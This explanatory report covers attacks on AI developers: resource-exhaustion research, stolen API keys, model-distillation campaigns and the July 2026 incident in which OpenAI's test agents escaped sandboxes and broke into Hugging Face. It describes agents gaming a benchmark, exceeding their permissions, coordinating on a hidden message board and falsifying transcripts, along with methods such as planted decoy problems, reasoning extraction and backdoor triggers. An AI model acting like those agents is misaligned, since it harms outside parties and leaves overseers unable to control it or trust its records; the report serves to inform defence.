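A company may prefer to blame attackers for its own mistakes, so a detailed admission of error is fairly good evidence that no attack caused the outage. A false admission would also be risky, since employees and suppliers could contradict it. OpenAI's account of 23 July, for example, fits Microsoft's record of an Azure incident in its West US region on the same date, although OpenAI did not name its provider.

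A vague explanation deserves much less weight. Anthropic could call an attack on its servers an "infrastructure issue" without saying anything false. It had been more specific on 28 August, less than a week before the overlapping outages, when it blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for another disruption. It may have had a contractual reason to say less about 3 September, or its engineers may not yet have known the cause.

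## Attacks made through the model's own interface

An attacker can harm an AI developer by sending requests that its service is built to accept. Someone can ask for answers that take an unusual amount of computing, run a model on a stolen account so that the owner gets the bill, or collect millions of answers to train a competing model. Traffic filters do little against these attacks because each request looks like a customer's. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accusations of model copying in 2026. Nearly all the evidence on deliberate attempts to exhaust computing capacity comes from researchers' tests.

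### Why long answers are expensive

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can process the tokens of a request largely in parallel, but it generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier work that found energy use and delay grow in proportion to the length of the answer. Longer inputs also take more computation, because the model compares each token with the ones before it, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. They take more memory as well, because the server keeps data about the whole conversation in memory until the answer is finished.

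Suppose that a server can produce 1 million tokens a minute. Ignoring the cost of reading the input, its capacity is:

answers per minute = 1,000,000 ÷ tokens per answer

The server can generate 5,000 answers of 200 tokens each, or 50 answers of 20,000 tokens each. An attacker who reliably triggered the longer answers could keep it fully occupied with less than one request a second, compared with the 20,000 requests a second used by the HTTP flood in the earlier example.

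Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, so a short question can produce thousands of tokens that the user may never see. *OverThink* (2025) notes that these models can use more than seven times as many tokens as others for the same task. It also compares the price of a million output tokens from GPT-3.5 in 2023, which was $1.50, with the $270 price for GPT-5.5 Pro. At those prices, a 20,000-token answer costs 3 cents from GPT-3.5 and $5.40 from GPT-5.5 Pro. The comparison sets a cheap model against a premium one, so it overstates how much the price of a typical answer has risen.

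Charging API customers for each token gives providers some protection against exhaustion attacks, because attackers using their own accounts would have to pay for the requests. Such an attack makes more sense when somebody else pays, which the attacker could arrange by using a free service, a flat-rate subscription or a stolen key, or by getting another company's software to send the expensive requests.

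### Research on exhausting a model

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov et al., 2021) described the basic attack before chatbots were in wide use. A sponge example is an input chosen to make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. Language models were especially vulnerable, partly because some texts break into many more tokens than others of the same length. Sponge examples often increased delay and energy use by a factor of about 30. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, the response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. The paper proposed measuring how much computing ordinary inputs need and cutting off any request that uses more.

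Researchers later turned to chatbots, where the length of the answer has the most effect on computing time. Geiping and colleagues (2024) made models less likely to produce the marker that ends an answer. A method called AutoDoS automatically built long-running requests without access to the model's internals, and its developers reported response times more than 250 times as long as normal.

*OverThink* describes an attack in which the attacker, without contacting the model, places a decoy problem in public text, such as a web page, and waits for somebody's application to retrieve it. The model then works through the decoy as well as the user's question. The user still gets a correct answer, but it takes longer, and the application's owner pays for the extra tokens. In the original experiments on OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, the slowdown reached 18 times on one set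 of questions and 46 times on another. If the number of tokens also grew 46 times, a 500-token answer would take 23,000.

The researchers also tried defences, including filtering or rephrasing outside text before it reaches the reasoning model. These defences add work to every request, and a filter may remove something the user needed.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) goes further, but the attacker must first plant a hidden trigger in the model and get a provider to deploy the altered version. The trigger keeps the model thinking instead of finishing its answer. It worked every time on the four open models tested, which ran until they reached their maximum length, and existing methods for shortening needless reasoning did not stop it. The maximum length still limits the damage, so a provider that stops answers at 4,000 tokens loses a fifth as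 much output capacity to each of these requests as one that allows 20,000. This attack is a greater concern for companies that run models from outside suppliers than for developers that run only their own.

Detection is difficult because reasoning models waste tokens even without an attack. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that they may write long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum such as 2+3. A provider that sees a very long answer can't easily tell whether it results from an attack, a hard problem or the model's usual tendency to produce long answers. The method in *Inducing Overthink* may make detection harder still. It searches automatically for problems that prolong a model's reasoning, using only the model's responses.

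As of October 2026, no commercial AI provider appears to have publicly confirmed an attack of this kind. The tests on commercial models measured individual requests, not whether an attacker could slow a large service for other customers. To do that, an attacker would have to keep thousands of servers busy at once, and providers limit how much each account can use.

The closest real case is that of Anonymous Sudan, which sometimes targeted pages or functions that required a lot of computing resources. OpenAI never disclosed whether the group used this method in November 2023.

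### Stolen accounts and keys

An API key works like a password for software. Anyone who has a copy can send requests, and the provider charges the key's owner. Programmers sometimes leave keys in public code or downloadable apps, and intruders find others in systems they break into. The database that DeepSeek left open in January 2025, for example, contained secret API keys.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how a French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys. Members of the same network stole AI keys during several break-ins. One of them then used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner risked having to pay for this use, and the provider's logs would have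 connected the attacks with the owner's account.

In 2024, the cloud-security company Sysdig called this kind of theft "LLMjacking" after finding attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach models from several providers. It calculated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, and later that year raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for a more expensive model. Both figures are estimates of the charges an attacker could run up by using a victim's full quota, not observed bills.

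In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group over a similar operation, accusing it of collecting exposed customer credentials, using them to enter Azure's AI services and selling access to others. Buyers used the service to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group was selling access to models with the safety limits removed, so its customers wanted more than free computing.

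Stolen keys also supply a large resale market. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but customers there can get around this through proxy services, often called "transfer stations". These services open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, add stolen keys, and send customers' requests through whichever account still works. According to a summary of a US committee's investigation, published by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, other programmers had copied and modified two of the open-source programs behind such services about 11,000 times.

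Many people use transfer stations just to talk to Claude. AI developers use them too, and some want Claude's answers as training material.

### How distillation copies a model's ability

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, so distillation differs from stealing a model, and the copy is usually incomplete.

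The teacher's reasoning is more valuable than its final answers because the intermediate steps contain the method. A student that sees only the result of a difficult calculation learns little about how to do the next one. A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts. In this kind of training, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the two kinds of training reinforce each other. A student that has learned from good examples can solve harder problems and then learn more from them.

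US developers generally forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. They also hide or summarise the models' reasoning, so people who want to copy a model have tried to make it reveal its reasoning.

### The campaign against OpenAI in July 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract what the company calls protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. The press coverage continued the next day. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the most complete summary of the numbers:

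- OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July, at a low volume.
- On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern.
- A wider investigation found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users.
- OpenAI had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

The 16,000 requests averaged fewer than four per user over two days. Most people who use ChatGPT for work would exceed that in a morning, so no reasonable limit per account would have stopped the requests.

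OpenAI's servers send some reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from where it left off. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the operators moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and got the model there to write it out in plain text. They did not break the encryption or enter a database. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

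Independent researchers had found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the researchers ran their tests in early July and that the attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the findings. OpenAI first noticed low-volume activity around the time of these tests, so some of the earliest requests could have been research, though OpenAI has not suggested this.

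OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. It did not disclose how many of the 15,000 users were in that cluster or how often the extraction succeeded. Johnson noted that the company gave no technical evidence for the attribution. When he asked for more detail, OpenAI declined "for security reasons".

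Some coverage made the campaign sound like an attempt to disable ChatGPT. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) wrote that more than 15,000 users had "attempted to launch a huge attack on the chatbot", though it also explained distillation. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the requests slowed the service.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The report attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

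In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, according to CyberScoop. The September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. These totals cover different periods, so the table includes a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
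| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The shorter periods may cover only the busiest part of a campaign, so even the daily averages are only roughly comparable.

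Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, compared with fewer than two a day per account in the July campaign against OpenAI. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

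Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's, and saved some of the exchanges for training. It sent almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded selected requests as well. If this is accurate, both companies sent private material to a foreign competitor without telling the people who had written it. Anthropic found Chinese surveillance data and live passwords for a Russian government database among the requests.

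Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model, then replayed the conversations to Claude to produce better training data.

Bans have limited effect on a company that never uses Claude directly. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that recorded their users' conversations. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations with American models. The customers would have paid for those conversations and decided what to ask.

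Other developers have described smaller or less detailed cases. Google reported one campaign that used more than 100,000 requests to try to copy its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get answers from American models, according to Just Security.

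### The replies and the limits of the evidence

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot also did not respond to The News International about OpenAI's accusation. In July, it had denied that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

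On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

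The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate training method, and Anthropic agrees. But Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using false identities and stolen payment details, and of using Claude to build competing models, which its terms prohibit. The ministry's argument does not address those accusations.

Critics also point to the lack of published evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials accused Moonshot in July, researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations. A strong model is poor evidence of copying, because good research could also produce one. Requests in a provider's logs are better evidence, but only the provider has the logs.

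Anthropic explained in February how it had identified the companies. It compared IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and sometimes other companies had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. This is more than OpenAI published, but Anthropic did not release the underlying records. Anthropic may have been able to make such specific claims about how the companies trained their models because their engineers used Claude for that work. For instance, SenseTime allegedly had Claude write the software for its distillation project, so Anthropic could have read the plans in the requests.

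Shared resellers seriously complicate attribution. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had connected with Alibaba, and one network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' traffic. An investigator who assigned every request from an account to one company would overcount that company's requests. Anthropic presumably tried to separate the traffic, but outsiders can't check how well it did.

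Anthropic also has reasons to publicise distillation and to prefer large numbers. Its February post uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the companies it accuses. Cheap Chinese models compete with its products, and NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But falsely accusing named companies would also be risky. The US agencies' advisory adds some support to Anthropic's claims, though less than it appears to if the agencies relied mostly on reports from the same developers.

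Chinese developers probably collected answers from American models on a large scale, since several providers describe similar methods and two separately identify Moonshot. The exact totals are much less certain. It is even harder to tell how much the answers improved the models trained on them, because that would require training the same models without those answers.

### Why copying rarely looks like a flood

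Someone copying a model through its interface needs the service to keep working, unlike an attacker who floods it to make it fail. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have needed a reliable service more than most if they were passing Claude's replies to their own customers, because an outage at Anthropic would have left those customers without an answer. In February, Anthropic described synchronised traffic across DeepSeek's accounts that seemed designed to spread the load and improve reliability. Someone using a stolen key also has a reason to keep the service running, and to keep the key's owner from noticing.

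These aims affect the amount of traffic. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day is about 35 a second, far below the 20,000 a second in the example HTTP flood. The whole campaign might have used little computing by a large provider's standards. If its 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would have kept between two and three of the example servers busy for three months. At an average of 20,000 tokens, they would have needed about 23 servers.

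A smaller provider might still suffer, and could mistake the copying for an HTTP flood. The suspicious requests to DeepSeek in early January 2025 may have been either. The content of the requests is a better clue than their number. A flood can repeat one useless request, but a copier needs varied questions about something worth learning, such as programming. The copier's questions also tend to follow a template, which is one of the signs Anthropic looks for.

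### Shared defences and their cost to customers

Providers use many of the same controls against resource exhaustion, stolen accounts and model copying. Each control has a weakness and inconveniences some legitimate users.

| Defence | Most useful against | Main weakness | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | One account that sends many or costly requests | Copiers can spread requests over thousands of accounts | Large jobs stop or have to wait |
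| Identity checks | Accounts opened in bulk under false names | A stolen key belongs to a customer who has passed the check | Delay, less privacy and exclusion of some users |
| Limits on answer length | Requests that trigger very long reasoning | Copiers can ask more questions with shorter answers | Difficult tasks may end unfinished |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Copying of the model's methods | Final answers are still useful for training | Users cannot check how the model reached an answer |

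A quota works better if it counts tokens or money instead of requests. In the earlier example, 50 requests a minute could occupy a whole server, but a limit of 100 requests a minute would let them through. A spending limit also caps the bill from a stolen key, although the thief can use up the owner's allowance and stop the owner's software from working. Quotas are much less effective against copying. A limit of 500 requests a day would have hindered Alibaba's accounts, but Alibaba could have opened more accounts to get around it. The limit would also have hindered a company whose software legitimately makes thousands of calls.

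Identity checks make new accounts more expensive. Anthropic asks some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. In February it tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because people who set up fraudulent accounts used those programmes most often. Honest students and new companies may have the most trouble producing the documents. The checks can also lead copiers to use stolen accounts instead, which would leave more customers charged for usage that wasn't theirs.

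Limits on what the model reveals cause less obvious problems. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training but also gives customers less to examine when an answer is wrong. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation before Claude's reasoning. Copiers had used such changes to make the model reveal its reasoning, but programmers might also use them to correct a mistake or shorten a long conversation. OpenAI has added checks that can hold back part of an answer if it might expose reasoning, so a false alarm can delay a legitimate reply.

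Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead copiers to switch to another. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, whose safeguards Zhipu employees had judged to be weaker. Providers therefore have a reason to share information about suspicious accounts, and OpenAI passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But when companies share this information, a customer whom one of them wrongly suspects may lose access to several providers.

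The US agencies also recommend that providers alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A ban would alert a copier, but altered answers could spoil the copier's training data unnoticed. They could also mislead a customer wrongly suspected of copying. If a provider receives 100 million honest requests a day and wrongly suspects one in 10,000, it will give 10,000 altered answers a day to people who have no reason to distrust them.

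## Break-ins at AI developers and model hosts, 2023 to 2026

An intruder inside a developer's systems could reach training methods, customers' data and the model weights, while copying a model through its interface yields only the model's answers. In the main break-ins on public record between 2023 and 2026, intruders mostly got internal discussions, passwords, keys and test data, and none of the companies reported stolen weights. The largest was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own AI agents.

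### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023, someone got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed new technology and copied details from their conversations. The New York Times made the break-in public in July 2024. According to the newspaper's sources, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and took no information about customers or partners.

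OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023 and informed its board. Executives decided against a public announcement because the intruder had not taken customer data. They did not notify the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not explained publicly why they believed that, or how it discovered the intrusion.

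The account came from anonymous sources, but OpenAI largely confirmed it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, had told the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed his description of the company's security and said it had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined.

### Secrets on Hugging Face's Spaces, 2024

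At the end of May 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access that week to Spaces, its service for building and sharing small AI applications. These applications often need passwords or keys for other services, which their owners can store on Spaces as "secrets". Hugging Face suspected that the intruder had reached some of these secrets, according to Dataconomy's *HuggingFace was hacked* (2024).

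Hugging Face cancelled the access tokens (its equivalent of API keys) that it found among the affected secrets and emailed their owners. It also advised all Spaces users to replace their tokens and switch to a type with narrower permissions. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* gives the same account but relied on the same announcement, so it does not independently confirm these details.

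Hugging Face could cancel its own tokens, but not keys issued by other companies. An intruder who copied one of those keys could have used it until its owner replaced it. Because a model host stores keys to many other companies' services, it is an attractive target even for someone with no interest in models. DeepSeek also exposed keys in January 2025, in an open database that could be read without a break-in.

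### Suppliers and shared software

AI developers can lose data through companies they hire. In November 2025, OpenAI told users of its API that an intruder had copied information about some of them from Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked visits to the API's website. The information included names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel had noticed the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI said the intruder had not obtained conversations, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

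Intruders can also get in through third-party software that a developer runs itself. JFrog's Artifactory stores software packages and supplies them to programmers and automated systems. OpenAI ran its own copy in its research environment, where AI agents under test found several flaws that JFrog had not known about. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to JFrog's notes on an updated version, which list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

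OpenAI's copy was separate from the cloud service that JFrog runs for its customers, and OpenAI did not report a break-in at JFrog. But any other organisation running the same version of Artifactory presumably had the same flaws until it installed the update. OpenAI's discovery eventually made those organisations safer, although OpenAI's agents used some of the flaws before JFrog could fix them.

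### The attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It set the models up as agents, which carry out a task by running commands on a computer. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with restricted internet access. Many got out, and over a weekend some broke into Hugging Face.

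The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the cybersecurity test; they let it continue |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents makes Artifactory unavailable |
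| 5 and 6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of Artifactory and blocks the routes it knows about |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
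| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts another investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release, carried out most of the attack. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The copies used here ran with reduced safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability.

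Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents for the test. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board.

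The attack involved too little traffic to set off filters that detect floods. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The example HTTP flood described earlier sends more requests than that in one second.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the attack

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system connected several signals from the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

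Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models. This required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they could run on the company's own computers without sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

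The main attacker in the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased model whose own developer had reduced its safeguards. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that AI agents had carried it out, but not who was running them or which model they used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked on 17 July whether the intrusion had affected its data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. Two days later, its monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, and investigators traced this to the cybersecurity test. The investigators found credentials for Hugging Face in an outside storage account that the agents had been using.

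Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The attribution is much stronger than for any DDoS attack on an AI company because two companies with separate logs found the same evidence, and OpenAI admitted responsibility even though this was embarrassing and legally risky.

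OpenAI's records of the agents' actions are not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. Hugging Face's logs are a useful check because Hugging Face, the victim, collected them independently.

### The agents' motive

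Researchers can study the agents' motive unusually well because the models write out their reasoning as they work. The test, called ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, some of which were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

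Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without exploiting the software. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting their calculated codes on 8 or 9 July, so they gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

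The investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises the agents' attempts to find solutions online, and Hugging Face also thought they were looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked. This explanation fits the records better, since agents that already had the codes had little use for more answers. Some of the 700 agents may still have been looking for solutions.

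Early reports also suggested that the models did not understand they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that they might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. The reasoning that OpenAI published in August supports Carreira's description but contradicts the suggestion that the models saw nothing wrong. One passage described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to solving the task. In another case, an agent paused after noting that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, and a second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

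### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They gained administrator-level control in several of the company's computing clusters less than 13 hours after first getting access. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system.

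This is much more than Hugging Face described on 16 July, when it mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face said then that it was still assessing the damage, and OpenAI later had the attackers' own records to work from.

The intrusion exposed little customer data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The agents also read some technical records of customers' search queries. But some agents copied private material into public parts of Hugging Face. One uploaded a private archive of test material in encrypted pieces, and another put a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have read them.

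Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. However, one agent changed source code in a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which nobody accepted. If the change had reached Hugging Face's live software, it could have harmed the many developers who download models from the site.

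The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said the agents had not compromised its own platform. The outside storage account belonged to a user of another company, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage at that company.

The damage to OpenAI's own research systems was worse. On 19 July, agents obtained administrator access to a cluster in its research environment and to tokens for the service that stores its cloud passwords. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, so the damage lasted after the earlier agents had stopped. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its products or customers' data, and its account of what the agents reached does not mention model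 weights.

### The response

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and asked users to replace their tokens as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an engineer within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so weekend alerts may have been too slow.

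OpenAI stopped the test on 19 and 20 July. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. On 25 July, 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack, along with models derived from it.

### Warning signs before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and did not act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the first message board and reach the internet. On 27 June, security staff found that agents in the ExploitGym test were using Artifactory to communicate and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

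The clearest sign was an outage in early July, when OpenAI's agents sent so many requests to Artifactory that it stopped working, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes. In effect, the agents had carried out an accidental denial-of-service attack on the company. The investigation that followed showed that they had also taken control of Artifactory.

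OpenAI responded to that discovery by rebuilding Artifactory, cancelling the agents' credentials and restricting what they could ask the service to do. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way out. The repairs fixed the flaws the agents had used but did not address their tendency to look for new ones. OpenAI says its security leaders did not know about the message board at the time or understand its importance.

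Most of this history comes from OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their report gives a longer period, beginning on 26 June, but almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the first message board in May, OpenAI's response to the outage or its plans to prevent another incident.

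Within those limits, the researchers' work is valuable. They read agents' unedited reasoning and were not paid, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. They acknowledge that OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information, and that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but not their conclusions.

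### An AI developer as the source of an attack

A person presumably chose the target in every earlier case, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He later said the attack was probably the first of its kind by something so autonomous.

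Model hosts have a particular reason to worry about attacks of this kind because they store the tests that developers use to measure their models, sometimes along with the solutions. An agent trying hard to pass a test therefore has a reason to go there. Two incidents at Hugging Face preceded the July attack. On 13 May, an OpenAI agent looking for a missing file searched the site with a user's exposed token. On 26 May, other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May incident was connected with the July attack, which makes the behaviour look more like a recurring tendency than a single accident.

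The usual ways of discouraging attackers don't work on agents, because agents don't fear arrest and a victim can't pay them to stop or make the attack unprofitable. But the company running them can switch them off. Investigators needed months to seize the servers behind RapperBot and Anonymous Sudan, whereas OpenAI could have ended this attack at any moment if it had known. Monitoring by OpenAI of its own agents would have protected Hugging Face better than anything Hugging Face could have done alone.

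The agents also had an advantage over the defenders, because they worked with reduced safeguards while commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate. Developers could reduce this problem by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models. Hugging Face advises having a suitable open-weight model ready before an incident.

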